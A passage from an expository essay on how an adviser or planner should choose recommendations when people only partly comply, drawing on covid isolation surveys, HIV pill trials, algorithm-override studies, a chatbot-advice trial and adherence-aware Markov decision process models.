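A planner that expects people not to follow its advice can make that prediction come true. In the floodgate example, where the break-even compliance rate is two-thirds, suppose the planner estimates compliance at 60% and advises both owners to leave their gates open. They do, and the city floods. This doesn't show whether the estimate was right, because the planner never asked anyone to close a gate. If the true rate was 80%, the advice cost the city $320,000 on average, and it will cost the same in every later storm until someone questions the estimate.

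Estlund describes a similar problem with two surgeons, Slice and Patch. A patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches up the wound, but surgery without stitching would make the death agonizing. Each surgeon plans to go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, because nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch. Each is doing the right thing given what the other will do, yet the patient seems to have grounds for complaint. Estlund concludes that some moral requirements apply to a combination of people's actions without applying to any one person. An adviser who speaks to each surgeon separately, and takes the other's plans as fixed, will tell neither to operate. An adviser who can speak to both should at least ask whether they would go back to the hospital together.

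Planning for non-compliance can also hide a better option from people who would have used it. Suppose a drug taken four times a day cures 90% of patients who keep to the schedule and 30% of those who don't, while a once-a-day drug cures 70% of both groups. If half of patients would keep to the schedule, the first drug cures 60% overall, so a doctor who has to choose one drug for everyone should choose the second. But this lowers the reliable patients' chance of a cure from 90% to 70%, and if the doctor never mentions the first drug, they won't know they had a better option.

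A third complaint is about fairness. Suppose a levee needs 1,000 hours of work and 100 households live behind it, so a fair share is 10 hours each. If only 50 households turn up, a planner has to ask each of them for 20 hours to finish the levee. Liam Murphy's dissertation, *Fair Morality*, objects to principles of this kind because they demand greater sacrifices from those who comply as fewer others do. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that this unfairness, rather than the size of the demands, is the real problem with utilitarianism. He proposes that a person who complies should never have to do more than they would if everyone complied. Under that limit, the 50 households would each work 10 hours and build only half the levee, which might not keep out any water.

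*Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) replies that people in need shouldn't have to suffer for others' failings either, and that their suffering would be much worse. This seems right when the choice is between ten extra hours of work and a flood. Murphy's complaint is still a good reason to pay the volunteers for the extra hours, or to bill the households that stayed at home. The planner also has a practical reason to heed it, because a request for 20 hours may drive away some of the 50 households and leave the rest with even more to do.

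### Publishing both plans

An adviser could publish both the plan that would be best if everyone followed it and the plan it recommends given how many people it expects to comply. This removes the need for Feldman's false advice. "Since about half of you won't come, we need 20 hours from each household that does" is a conditional recommendation that both actualists and possibilists can accept. The volunteers can also see that half of their work makes up for absent neighbours.

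Estlund has argued for this kind of openness in political philosophy. *A Little Bit Utopian?* (2013) quotes him as saying that there is value in knowing whether a theory is proposing an approximation to justice or "something more realistic but more concessive", and a concession made for good reasons is still a concession.

Publishing both plans works best when one person's choice doesn't affect another's result. In the drug example, if every patient chose the right drug for themselves, the cure rate would rise from 70% to 80%. But some patients will overrate their discipline, and if a share f of the unreliable patients wrongly choose the four-times-a-day drug, the cure rate is 80 − 20f per cent. Offering both drugs therefore cures more patients than prescribing the once-a-day drug to everyone, as long as fewer than half of the unreliable patients misjudge themselves.

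When people's choices affect each other, publishing two plans can be worse than publishing either one alone. If one floodgate owner follows the ideal plan and closes, while the other follows the cautious plan and stays open, the city pays for closing a gate and floods anyway. Publishing the expected level of compliance can also lower it, because people who learn that an evacuation plan will work even if 40% of them ignore it have an obvious reason to ignore it themselves.

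For a plan like this, the planner should publish the ideal plan but ask people to follow only one instruction at a time. It could tell both floodgate owners to leave their gates open for now, explain that closing both would be better, and promise to change the instruction as soon as both commit to closing.

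## How many people follow advice, and how this is measured

In the floodgate example, a planner that estimated compliance at 60% when it was 80% gave the wrong advice in every storm. Real advisers usually must base their estimates on studies of other people in other circumstances. Published compliance rates range from under 20% to 98%. Much of that variation comes from how researchers counted compliance, so a planner needs to know what a figure measures before using it.

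### What people intend and what they do

During the covid-19 pandemic, the UK asked anyone with a new cough, a fever or a loss of taste or smell to stay at home, request a test and, if it was positive, name their close contacts. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 online surveys of about 2,000 people each, run between March 2020 and January 2021. In the last survey, 62% of people without symptoms said they would request a test if they developed them, and 71% said they would not leave home. Among people who had had symptoms in the past week, 22% had requested a test, compared with 18% over the whole period.

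Some of that gap comes from people failing to do what they intended. But different people answered the two questions. Those without symptoms imagined a clear case of covid, while those with symptoms often had a mild cough and another explanation for it. The most common reason people gave for not requesting a test, at 21%, was that they didn't think covid was the cause of their symptoms. Only about half of all respondents could identify the main symptoms of covid. A city that asks residents in spring whether they would obey an evacuation order has the same problem. Residents will picture an obvious emergency, but the real order may come while the storm's path is still uncertain.

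The isolation rate depended heavily on the definition of isolation. Over the whole period, 20% of people with symptoms said they had not left home since the symptoms began. But by October 2020 the rules required only ten days at home, so from that month the surveys also asked how soon people had first gone out. Ignoring outings after the tenth day raised the rate in the last survey from 31% to 52%. Both rates come from only 83 people, so the pooled figure of 42.5% for October to January is more reliable.

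These are the corrected numbers. A notice in the *BMJ*, also titled *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (2022), explains that the original analysis could not properly identify people who had answered more than one survey, and put some respondents in the wrong socioeconomic grade. The researchers reran the analysis, and they and the journal's editors agreed that the main findings were still reliable.

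The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) got much higher rates by surveying people who had tested positive. In a survey done around the same time as Smith and colleagues' last one, 86% of those with symptoms said they had fully complied while waiting for their result. The two surveys differ mainly in whom they sampled. People who get tested have already followed one part of the plan, so the ONS sample left out most of those who had ignored it from the start.

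Neither rate shows how well the whole plan worked, because its steps had to succeed one after another. Smith and colleagues estimated that 24.5% of people with symptoms requested a test in late October 2020, while official infection and testing figures implied 32–52%. About 75% of people who tested positive named at least one contact, and 59% of those whom the tracing service told to isolate said they had stayed at home. If the steps were independent, the chance that an infected person's contact was traced and stayed at home was between 11% and 23%. The plan therefore missed most of the people it was meant to reach, even though most people complied with each step after the first.

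Naming contacts is also the only case here where behaviour came close to intention, as 82% of people had said they would do it. It may help that a tracer phones people to ask for their contacts, while nobody phones to check whether they have booked a test. The comparison slightly overstates how well people followed through, because someone who named only one of five contacts still counted as having complied.

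### Lapses that matter and lapses that don't

A yes-or-no measure of self-isolation counts someone who walks a dog the same as someone who goes to a party. Robin, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) separated these kinds of outing in *Understanding adherence to self-isolation in the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic*. They surveyed people in England whom public health teams had contacted early in 2020, 250 of whom recalled advice to isolate. Of these, 63% said they had never gone out, 20% said they had gone out only to exercise or walk a dog, and 16% said they had gone out for riskier reasons such as shopping or seeing friends. A yes-or-no measure would put non-compliance at 37%, more than twice the share who took the riskier outings.

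The distinction seems to have been real. Among people who went out only to exercise or walk a dog, 10% had been close to someone indoors away from home, compared with 27% of those who went out for other reasons. In interviews, people described choosing times and places where they expected to meet nobody.

We can't conclude from the survey that most lapses are harmless. Only 9% of the people invited responded, six to nine months after the event, and they were probably more dutiful than average. None reported going out to work, but in Smith and colleagues' surveys, work was the second most common reason for breaking isolation, at 16%, behind a trip for groceries or medicine.

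A planner should therefore weight lapses by the harm they do. In the coastal city, a household that leaves at three o'clock instead of two has not complied, but it is out of the flood zone when the water arrives. A simple count of lapses would overstate the harm in this case, but it can also understate it, as when the few households that stay are all on the lowest street.

### How far to trust what people report

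Nearly all the pandemic figures are self-reported. HIV prevention trials show how inaccurate self-reports can be, because a blood test can check whether participants took their medicine. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. As a daily pill, it cuts the risk by more than 90% when people take it consistently.

The VOICE trial tested PrEP pills and a vaginal gel among 5,029 women in Uganda, Zimbabwe and South Africa. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* (van der Straten, Brown and colleagues, 2016) compared drug levels in 472 of these women with what they had reported. In the pill group, 69% had no sign of having taken a single dose in the past week, but only 4% told an interviewer they had taken none. The figure was 6% when women answered on a computer and 8% according to counts of unused pills.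 A model combining all three measures would have correctly distinguished a woman who had taken the drug from one who hadn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Attendance was no guide either. According to *Understanding women's motivations to participate in MTN-003/VOICE*, more than 90% of the women stayed in the trial.

In FEM-PrEP, a similar trial of 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania, interviewers encouraged honest answers by telling women that nobody expected perfection, and were trained not to react to what they heard. Even so, Agot, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*, found that women reported taking the pill on at least six of the past seven days at 95% of visits, but that blood levels supported only 38% of those reports and 26% of near-perfect pill counts.

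Self-reports overstate adherence by amounts that vary too much for a standard correction to work. *A systematic review of adherence to oral pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV* compares FEM-PrEP with TDF2, a successful trial in Botswana. Self-reported compliance was nearly the same, at 95% in FEM-PrEP and 94% in TDF2. But among participants who stayed free of HIV, the drug was detectable in only 24% of those in FEM-PrEP, compared with 80% of those in TDF2.

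People are much more reliable when they say they haven't followed advice than when they say they have. In VOICE's pill group, all 11 women who told an interviewer that they had taken nothing that week had no drug in their blood. Of the 295 who said they had taken at least one dose, 67% also had none. An adviser who has told households to evacuate can therefore usually believe those that say they are staying, but should be more skeptical of those that say they are packing.

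Blood tests also have errors, most of which overstate adherence. Drug levels in plasma reflect only the last few days, so a woman who took a pill just before her appointment could be mistaken for a regular user. The 31% in VOICE who had some drug in their blood were not necessarily taking it daily.

Neither trial found that the pills prevented HIV, probably because most women weren't taking them. A planner that trusted the self-reports would have wrongly concluded that the drug doesn't work and stopped recommending it.

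A blood test can't confirm that someone stayed at home, as they reported in a pandemic survey. These surveys were anonymous, and people had less reason to please a website than a nurse, so they may have exaggerated their compliance less, though probably still to some extent. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Behavior Related to COVID-19 Testing*, a review of such research, notes that studies which had people record their behaviour daily tended to find lower compliance than studies which asked afterwards.

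### Who complies, and whether lapses cluster

In Smith and colleagues' main analysis, women had nearly twice men's odds of fully isolating, and people in key jobs such as health care and food supply had about half the odds of other workers. Older people isolated more, and people in financial difficulty isolated less. When the researchers ignored outings after the tenth day, which left them with fewer surveys, none of these differences passed their strict test of significance. A planner can use the pattern as a hint about which groups to look at more closely, but shouldn't write a different plan for men because of it.

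Given the link with money, key workers and people short of cash may have wanted to isolate but been unable to afford it. If so, sick pay would do more to help them isolate than another message. Similarly, Robin and colleagues found that people who couldn't get groceries delivered were more likely to make riskier outings.

Compliance also varied with how ill people felt. An Office for National Statistics survey of people who had been in contact with a case found that 94% of those who developed symptoms complied fully, against 86% of those who didn't, some of whom could still have been infectious. Among people who tested positive, 86% of those with earlier symptoms complied before the result. Of all those who tested positive, 98% complied in the 24 hours after the result and 94% for the rest of the period. People seem to comply best when they are sure that the advice applies to them.

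An average also doesn't show how lapses are spread among people. Suppose a group of women takes 40% of its daily pills. If two women in five take every pill and the rest take none, 40% of them are well protected, but if every woman takes two pills in five, perhaps none of them is. Researchers need to measure the same women repeatedly to tell these cases apart. *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial* reports that the FEM-PrEP researchers scored drug levels from 0 (few or no doses) to 5 (a dose nearly every day) for each four-week interval between visits. A woman who takes the pill only in some months might respond to a reminder or a simpler routine, but one who never starts presumably has reasons that a reminder wouldn't address.

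### How compliance changes over time

Compliance with a repeated task usually falls over time. The best-known figure, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite from a 2003 World Health Organization report, is that compliance with long-term treatment of chronic illness is as low as 50%. Because this figure covers all chronic illnesses, it is a reason to expect low compliance rather than an estimate for any particular treatment.

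Newer HIV trials show adherence falling over time. In PURPOSE 2, which enrolled mostly gay and bisexual men in the Americas, compliance with a daily pill was 82% after two months and 62% after a year, according to *Recent Developments in HIV Antivirals*. *Comparison of adherence measurement tools used in a pre-exposure prophylaxis demonstration study* reports that adherence among female sex workers in Benin fell whether measured by blood levels, self-report or pill counts. In FEM-PrEP, self-reports also became less accurate. Blood levels supported between 27% and 56% of them after four weeks, depending on the measure, and between 23% and 30% after a year. A planner that monitored only self-reports in that trial would have seen steady use while actual use fell.

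Reducing what advice asks of people can work better than making the advice more persuasive. PURPOSE 1, a trial among African women, compared daily pills with an injection of the drug lenacapavir every six months. *Lenacapavir in the Treatment and Prevention of HIV-1 Infection*, a review from November 2026, reports that most of the women tested in the pill groups had drug levels showing low compliance, and that the levels fell over time. The injection prevented essentially all infections, in large part because the women who received it didn't have to remember a daily dose.

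During the pandemic, the share of people in England who intended to isolate if they developed symptoms fell, while reported isolation rose. Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, found that 81% intended to isolate in the first lockdown, 73% the following summer, and about 66% in the two later lockdowns. The surveys switched to a stricter wording in October 2020, which may explain some of the drop from 73% to 66% but not the earlier one. Reported isolation was flat until October and then rose. Isolation had become a legal duty in late September, so more people may have stayed at home, or fewer may have been willing to admit going out.

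In England, fewer people said they had fully isolated after a positive test once the legal duty to do so ended on 24 February 2022. The Office for National Statistics' *Coronavirus and self-isolation after testing positive in England* (2021) put the share at 75% in November 2021. Later surveys by the Office found 80% in February 2022, before the duty ended, then 64% in early March, 53% in the middle of the month and 51% at the end. The Office changed how it found respondents before the last two surveys, so those may not be comparable with the others, but the fall to 64% came before the change. Even in the mid-March survey, 98% of people agreed that following the advice was important, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Coronavirus and self-isolation after testing positive in England* (2022).

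A planner that can only recommend should therefore be wary of compliance rates from places where the same instruction was an order. In England, at least half of those asked to isolate still did so when it was only advice. But a plan that needed 75% of them to isolate would have failed in March, even though it would have worked in February, when isolation was still an order.

### Professionals who overrule an algorithm

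People at work often have their own information, and their compliance can be measured from business records. In a field experiment at a retailer of car parts, Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, who describe the experiment, add that overrides raised profits on products whose sales were growing and lowered them on products in decline.

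Overrides probably helped on newer products because the tool had little sales history for them and the merchants had information it lacked. The 29% compliance rate was bad for this company on average, but 100% would not have been the right target, because forcing full compliance would have recovered the losses on old products and given up the gains on new ones. The retailer would probably do better to let merchants decide about new products and require them to justify any override on an old one.

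In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm told packers which size of box to use for each order, but did not account for items that fold or squash. Packers sometimes used a smaller box than it recommended because they could see everything would fit. Sometimes they used a larger one, perhaps to save effort. Sun and colleagues identified the orders where a packer was more likely than not to overrule the algorithm, and changed the recommendations for those orders. Non-compliance fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

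The fall in packing time matters more than the fall in non-compliance, because any adviser can get perfect compliance, and achieve nothing, by recommending what people were going to do anyway. The Alibaba result also means that a compliance rate depends on the particular recommendations as well as on the people who receive them. A planner that measures compliance under one plan and then writes a very different plan has to measure it again.

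Professionals don't necessarily learn from experience to follow good advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor finds out whether a machine was right only when she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy. If she overrules a recommendation to act, she doesn't learn whether it was correct. Under some conditions, even a perfectly rational doctor keeps overruling a good machine indefinitely.

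### Advice from chatbots

Users of AI chatbots report far higher compliance than the merchants showed. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 UK residents. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

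So did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had no instructions to give advice. The 16-point difference is better evidence of what the advice sessions added than the 75.6% is, but it still doesn't show how many people would have done the same things without a chatbot. Someone who says she wants to exercise more, hears that she should take a daily walk, and takes one may be an always-taker. People can also steer a chatbot's advice towards something they already like.

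People did not clearly follow high-stakes advice less often than low-stakes advice. Compliance was lowest for the most severe problems, but 62% of people still said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues interpret this as a worrying failure to adjust to risk. They may be right, but few conversations in the trial involved very high stakes, and a one-off chat about changing jobs is very different from an order to leave home. Compliance rose slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, when the model had personal details about the user, though systems that remember months of conversation might increase it more.

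Following the advice didn't make people better off in any way the trial could detect. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who didn't, but this was also true within the hobby group. People who are ready to change something may both take advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. An adviser that measured success by compliance would have judged this trial very successful.

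Research from 2026 covers attitudes more than actions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use rather than with personalisation. A compliance rate measured in a first conversation may therefore not hold after many more. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were just as persuaded by AI on everyday moral dilemmas. People's stated trust in an AI adviser therefore appears to be a poor predictor of whether they will listen to it.

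The merchants were experts receiving advice they hadn't asked for, in an experiment that tracked each override, while the chatbot users had chosen the topic and reported on themselves. The gap between the merchants' 29% and the chatbot users' 76% therefore doesn't mean that the public trusts machines more than professionals do.

### Which numbers carry over to a new setting

| Setting | Measure | Rate | Main weakness |
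|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting a covid test, UK 2020–21 (Smith and colleagues) | Online survey | 18% | Many people had symptoms with another cause |
| Isolating with symptoms, UK 2020–21 (Smith and colleagues) | Online survey | 42.5% in the first ten days | Self-report, counts harmless outings as breaches |
| Isolating after a positive test, England 2022 (Office for National Statistics) | Telephone survey | 80% as a legal duty, 51–64% as advice | Leaves out people who never took a test |
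| Isolating on official advice, England 2020 (Robin and colleagues) | Survey 6–9 months later | 63% never went out, 84% avoided riskier outings | 9% response rate |
| Long-term treatment (WHO, in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet) | Summary figure | As low as 50% | One figure for very different treatments |
| Daily HIV pill, VOICE (van der Straten and colleagues) | Blood test | 31% had taken any in the past week | Can't confirm daily use |
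| Near-daily HIV pill, FEM-PrEP (Agot and colleagues) | Self-report checked by blood test | 38% of reports held up | One pill before a visit could pass |
| Car-parts merchants (Kesavan and Kushwaha) | Field experiment | 29% | One retailer, and some overrides helped |
| Alibaba packers (Sun and colleagues) | Changed recommendations | Non-compliance fell by 19.3% | A relative change, so it gives no level |
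| Personal advice from a chatbot (Luettgau and colleagues) | Self-report after 2–3 weeks | 75.6%, against 59.5% for hobby chats | Unknown how many would have acted anyway |
| Mandatory evacuation, Hurricane Irma | Phone locations | 58%, against 33% with no order | Officials gave orders where more people would have left anyway |

None of these levels can safely be applied to a different kind of plan. Adherence varies widely even for the same pill. *Synthesis of protective oral PrEP adherence levels in cisgender women* reports that the share of blood samples with no detectable drug was 19% in two trials, 44% in a third, 64% in FEM-PrEP and 71% in VOICE. A planner that applied the 19% figure to the women in VOICE would have greatly overestimated their adherence.

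The level of adherence found in one study can carry over to another when the people, the task and the adviser's authority are all similar. VOICE and FEM-PrEP found low use of a daily pill among African women, and years later PURPOSE 1 did too. The blood tests from the two earlier trials would have given the planners of PURPOSE 1 a good estimate, while the 82% from the early months of PURPOSE 2 would have been too high.

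The Irma figure is the best starting point for the coastal city because it measures the same action and comes from phone location records. However, it covers only one storm in one state, and officials were giving orders rather than an AI giving advice. The planner might reasonably allow for 35% to 75% of people leaving under an order. The phone records suggest that 25% or less leave because of the order, which is the share the plan can change. The chatbot trial's 75.6% does not belong in that estimate, even though it is the only figure in the table that comes from people taking advice from an AI.

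## Computing the best advice for a known level of compliance

For the coastal city, the evidence supported only a wide range of compliance levels. Suppose for now that the planner knows the exact level and what people do when they ignore its advice. It can then look for the recommendations that give the best result when people follow some and ignore others, rather than the plan that would work best if everyone obeyed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to do this for decisions made over time, which is no harder than ordinary planning.

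### Planning with blended actions

They call their model an adherence-aware Markov decision process. In each state, the effective policy is a weighted average:

effective policy = θ × recommendation + (1 − θ) × baseline.

In the simplest version, each decision whether to follow the advice is independent of the others, so someone who followed it today is no more or less likely to follow it tomorrow.

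Ordinary planning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward from the best action there plus the value of wherever that action leads. Later rewards count for less. The discount factor λ, between 0 and 1, is what a reward of 1 is worth if it arrives one period later. Write r(s, a) for the reward from action a in state s, P(s′|s, a) for the chance that it leads to state s′, and b for the baseline action. The modified equation is

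v(s) = maxₐ { θ[r(s, a) + λ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)] + (1 − θ)[r(s, b) + λ Σ P(s′|s, b) v(s′)] }.

The first bracket covers people who comply and the second covers people who don't. The planner's choice, a, appears only in the first. Non-compliance still affects that choice, because the values v(s′) of later states account for people ignoring advice in those states.

The equation has the same form as the ordinary one if "recommend a" counts as an action with its own blended rewards and transitions:

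r′(s, a) = θ r(s, a) + (1 − θ) r(s, b)

P′(s′|s, a) = θ P(s′|s, a) + (1 − θ) P(s′|s, b).

In the city with one bridge, releasing two districts at once jams the bridge half the time, and releasing one never does. Suppose that without advice people leave two districts at a time, and that in 80% of hours they obey an instruction to go one at a time. "Recommend one district" is then an action that moves an average of 1.2 districts an hour and has a 10% chance of causing a jam. If each jam lasts three hours, the city moves about 0.92 districts an hour over the long run, compared with 0.8 without advice and 1 with full compliance.

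Once the planner has blended the actions, standard methods solve the problem. Value iteration, for example, sets every v(s) to zero and then repeatedly updates the values using the right-hand side of the equation. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most λ. The best advice can always be one fixed instruction for each state, with no randomising and no need to remember what happened before, so it is easier to print on a leaflet.

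### A plan that fails at 90% compliance

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use an abstract problem with five states to illustrate the danger of ignoring compliance. They suggest that one state could represent a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing, and the rest of the problem can also have a medical interpretation.

In State 1, a doctor chooses between a new drug (State 2) and the usual one (State 3). The new drug brings an immediate benefit of 0.1 and the usual drug brings none. The doctor then chooses a follow-up treatment, which leads either to recovery (State 4), worth 1 in every later period, or to lasting illness (State 5), worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, recovery is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5 at the start, and the new drug's immediate benefit is worth 0.05.

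Without advice, the doctor prescribes the usual drug and the right follow-up, which is worth 0.50. If she prescribed the new drug, she would choose the wrong follow-up. The algorithm recommends the new drug with the right follow-up, which is worth 0.55 if she complies fully. Its plan also gives the wrong follow-up for patients on the usual drug. An optimiser that assumes full compliance can make this error because it assumes no patient will be on the usual drug, so the error doesn't lower the value it calculates for the plan.

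The patient stays ill whenever the doctor follows exactly one of the two instructions, which happens with probability 2θ(1 − θ). The advice is therefore worth

0.05θ + 0.5[1 − 2θ(1 − θ)] = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95).

This advice does better than no advice only if compliance is above 95%. At 90% compliance it is worth 0.455. Its value is lowest at 47.5% compliance, where it is worth about 0.274, little more than half of what the doctor achieves alone.

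Correcting the instruction for patients on the usual drug does not reduce the plan's value under full compliance. With the correction, the patient stays ill only if the doctor prescribes the new drug and ignores the advice on follow-up, which has probability θ(1 − θ). The corrected plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9), so it breaks even at 90% compliance.

| Compliance | Standard plan | Amended plan | Best advice |
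|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 0.274 | 0.399 | 0.500 (keep the usual drug) |
| 80% | 0.380 | 0.460 | 0.500 (keep the usual drug) |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.500 (either) |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.524 (amended plan) |
| 100% | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 (either version) |

When compliance is between 90% and 95%, the standard plan does harm and the amended one helps, although ordinary planning rates them equally. A plan for people who partly comply needs good instructions even for the situations it is meant to prevent. For example, an evacuation plan that sends everyone inland should still include sensible advice for a family that has already set off along the coast.

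### What the planner can rely on

The absolute loss from ignoring compliance has no upper limit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any compliance level strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount, there is a problem in which the ideal plan does worse than no advice by at least that amount. Their proof uses the same five states and moves the discount factor towards 1, which increases the loss from a lasting illness. However, the value of recovery grows at the same rate, and the loss in this example never exceeds half of the baseline value. A larger proportional loss would require a final state with negative value, which real planners do sometimes face. The theorem also concerns problems constructed to produce large losses, so it doesn't show how often such losses occur.

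Advice computed for the true compliance level never does worse than the baseline, because the planner can always recommend what people already do. The value of the best advice also never falls as compliance rises. A planner facing 80% compliance can reproduce the results of 60% compliance by giving the advice designed for 60% with probability 3/4 and recommending the baseline otherwise, so its best advice must do at least as well. In the floodgate example, raising compliance from 10% to 30% increased the expected loss because the plan stayed fixed. At either compliance level, a planner free to revise its advice would have told both owners to leave their gates open.

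These guarantees depend on the planner knowing the true compliance level. If it assumes 95% compliance and recommends the amended plan when the true figure is 80%, the result is 0.46, which is worse than the doctor would have done alone. The advice is safer when compliance is higher than expected. Advice computed for compliance level θ gives the best guaranteed result even if an adversary picks when people comply, provided they comply with probability at least θ each time.

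The best advice changes in jumps as compliance, θ, changes. There are finitely many ways to assign one instruction to each state, and the value of each varies smoothly with θ, so the best one switches at a finite number of points. The doctor's problem has a single jump, at 90%. If recommending the baseline is best at some level of compliance, it is also best at every lower level. Some version of the ideal plan is always best when compliance is close enough to full. A rough estimate of compliance is therefore usually enough, because the planner needs to know only which side of a jump it is on.

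The planner can ignore compliance if its decisions don't affect later ones. A doctor who sees a series of unrelated patients, and makes one decision about each, should get the same recommendations at every compliance level. Non-compliance makes the results worse but doesn't change which treatment is best to recommend. The planner can also ignore compliance in any state from which the baseline already achieves the best possible result, because it can recommend what people were going to do anyway. Both results assume a single decision-maker, so they don't cover cases like the two floodgate owners.

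The best advice also depends on whether compliance is drawn afresh for every decision. If each doctor instead follows either the whole plan or none of it, no patient gets half of the plan. The standard plan is then worth 0.5 + 0.05θ, which beats the baseline at any compliance level above zero. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the ideal plan is always best under such all-or-nothing compliance. If half of doctors follow everything and half follow nothing, a planner that treats this as a 50% chance at each decision will recommend the usual drug and give up a gain of 0.025. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open what the best advice is for some patterns in between, such as a doctor who always ignores one particular instruction.

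### When half-following an algorithm beats following it

Partial compliance can also look good with the same five states. Suppose State 5 is an even better recovery, worth 2 in every period. Without advice, the doctor would now choose the best follow-up for the new drug but would never prescribe that drug. The algorithm recommends the best follow-up for the usual drug but never recommends the usual drug itself. If the doctor follows exactly one of the two instructions, the drug and follow-up match by luck, and the patient gets the better recovery.

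The algorithm's advice is now worth 0.5 + 1.05θ − θ². This value peaks at about 0.776 when compliance is 52.5%, compared with 0.50 for the doctor alone and 0.55 for full compliance. It is higher than both at every compliance level between 5% and 100%.

Lower compliance can improve results only when neither the baseline nor the algorithm's plan is the best available, so the plan should be fixed rather than compliance reduced. A plan that recommends the new drug, and the better follow-up whichever drug the patient takes, is worth 1.05 under full compliance and still about 0.91 at 52.5% compliance. In practice, the planner may not detect the mistake in its plan, as with the car-parts tool's advice on newer products. If results improve when people ignore its advice, the planner should check its model before trying to raise compliance.

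### Machines and patients

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ran their method on two standard test problems with a discount factor of 0.99. In the first, a machine wears out through a series of states until it breaks. It earns 20 a period while it works, 18 or 10 while under repair, and nothing when broken. The best plan with full compliance starts repairs about halfway through the decline. In the second, a patient moves between five health states and may die. Each period alive is worth 20 on a low dose of a drug, 15 on a medium dose and 10 on a high dose, because stronger treatment is more invasive. The ideal plan gives a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three.

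They then compared the ideal plan with the best advice at each compliance level.

| Baseline | Largest loss from recommending the ideal plan | Where the ideal plan does well |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: never repair | 13.34% | Best from 88% compliance |
| Machine: repair only after a breakdown | 4.01% | Within 0.5% of the best from 35% |
| Patient: always a low dose | 6.52% | Best from 82% |
| Patient: always a medium dose | 0.97% | Best from 51% |
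| Patient: always a high dose | Close to 0% | Best from 20% |

The percentages compare the ideal plan with better advice at the same compliance level, so they don't imply that the ideal plan did worse than no advice. They are far smaller than you might expect from the theorem about unlimited losses. Two stylised problems can't establish what is typical, but they show that ignoring compliance sometimes does little harm.

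The baseline, which is what people do when they don't follow the advice, matters at least as much as the compliance level. At 50% compliance, the ideal dosing plan is still the best advice if the baseline is a high dose, but not if it is a low one. An adviser therefore has to know both how often people ignore it and what they do instead. For example, a household that ignores an evacuation order and goes to a neighbour's house on a hill needs different planning from one that stays in a basement.

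Low compliance can also be a reason to give advice sooner. Suppose a machine will break in six months, and each month its owner has a 30% chance of acting on a reminder to repair it. If the planner sends reminders only in the last two months, there is a 49% chance that the owner ignores them all, compared with 12% if it sends one every month. If an early repair costs little, the planner should start much earlier than it would with an owner who always listened. This works only if the owner's lapses are independent, because someone who has decided never to repair the machine will ignore every reminder.

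### When to say nothing

In the model so far, saying nothing has the same effect as recommending the baseline, so the planner has no reason to prefer silence. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds an option to withhold advice, called "defer". It also defines compliance differently, as the total chance θ that a person takes the recommended action after hearing the advice, whether or not they would have taken it anyway. This chance can vary with the state and the action.

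Under this definition, advice can backfire. If a driver would take the inland road 95% of the time unprompted, but only 90% of the time when told to, the planner should give no advice. Some people resent being told to do what they were already doing, but an average that is too low for this driver could produce the same numbers.

A more common reason to withhold advice is that constant advice is annoying. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed penalty β from the planner's reward for each piece of advice. They prove that the planner then gives advice only in states where doing so, and giving the best advice from then on, would improve the result by at least β compared with never advising again. The alternative is to limit the planner to at most D pieces of advice on average.

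Setting a budget for alerts and subtracting a penalty for each one can lead to the same choice. Suppose a city could send three alerts during a storm, which would save 400, 60 and 20 hours of travel regardless of which others it sends. With a budget of one alert, it sends the first. It would make the same choice if each alert carried a penalty of between 60 and 400 hours. A budget is easier for an emergency manager to set, because few people could say how many hours of traffic would be as bad as an unwanted alert.

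Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a grid collecting stars and avoiding walls. They simulated one player who chased stars and another who avoided walls. Both followed 70% of suggestions to climb two squares at once and 90% of all other advice. Each star was worth 1, and each piece of advice carried a penalty of 0.3. The planner mostly left the star-chaser alone in the opening stretch, which was full of stars and had almost no walls. It mostly left the cautious player alone in the next stretch, which was nearly all walls. The planner identified where each player needed help, but because the players were simulated, the test doesn't show whether real people would follow advice more readily if they heard it less often.

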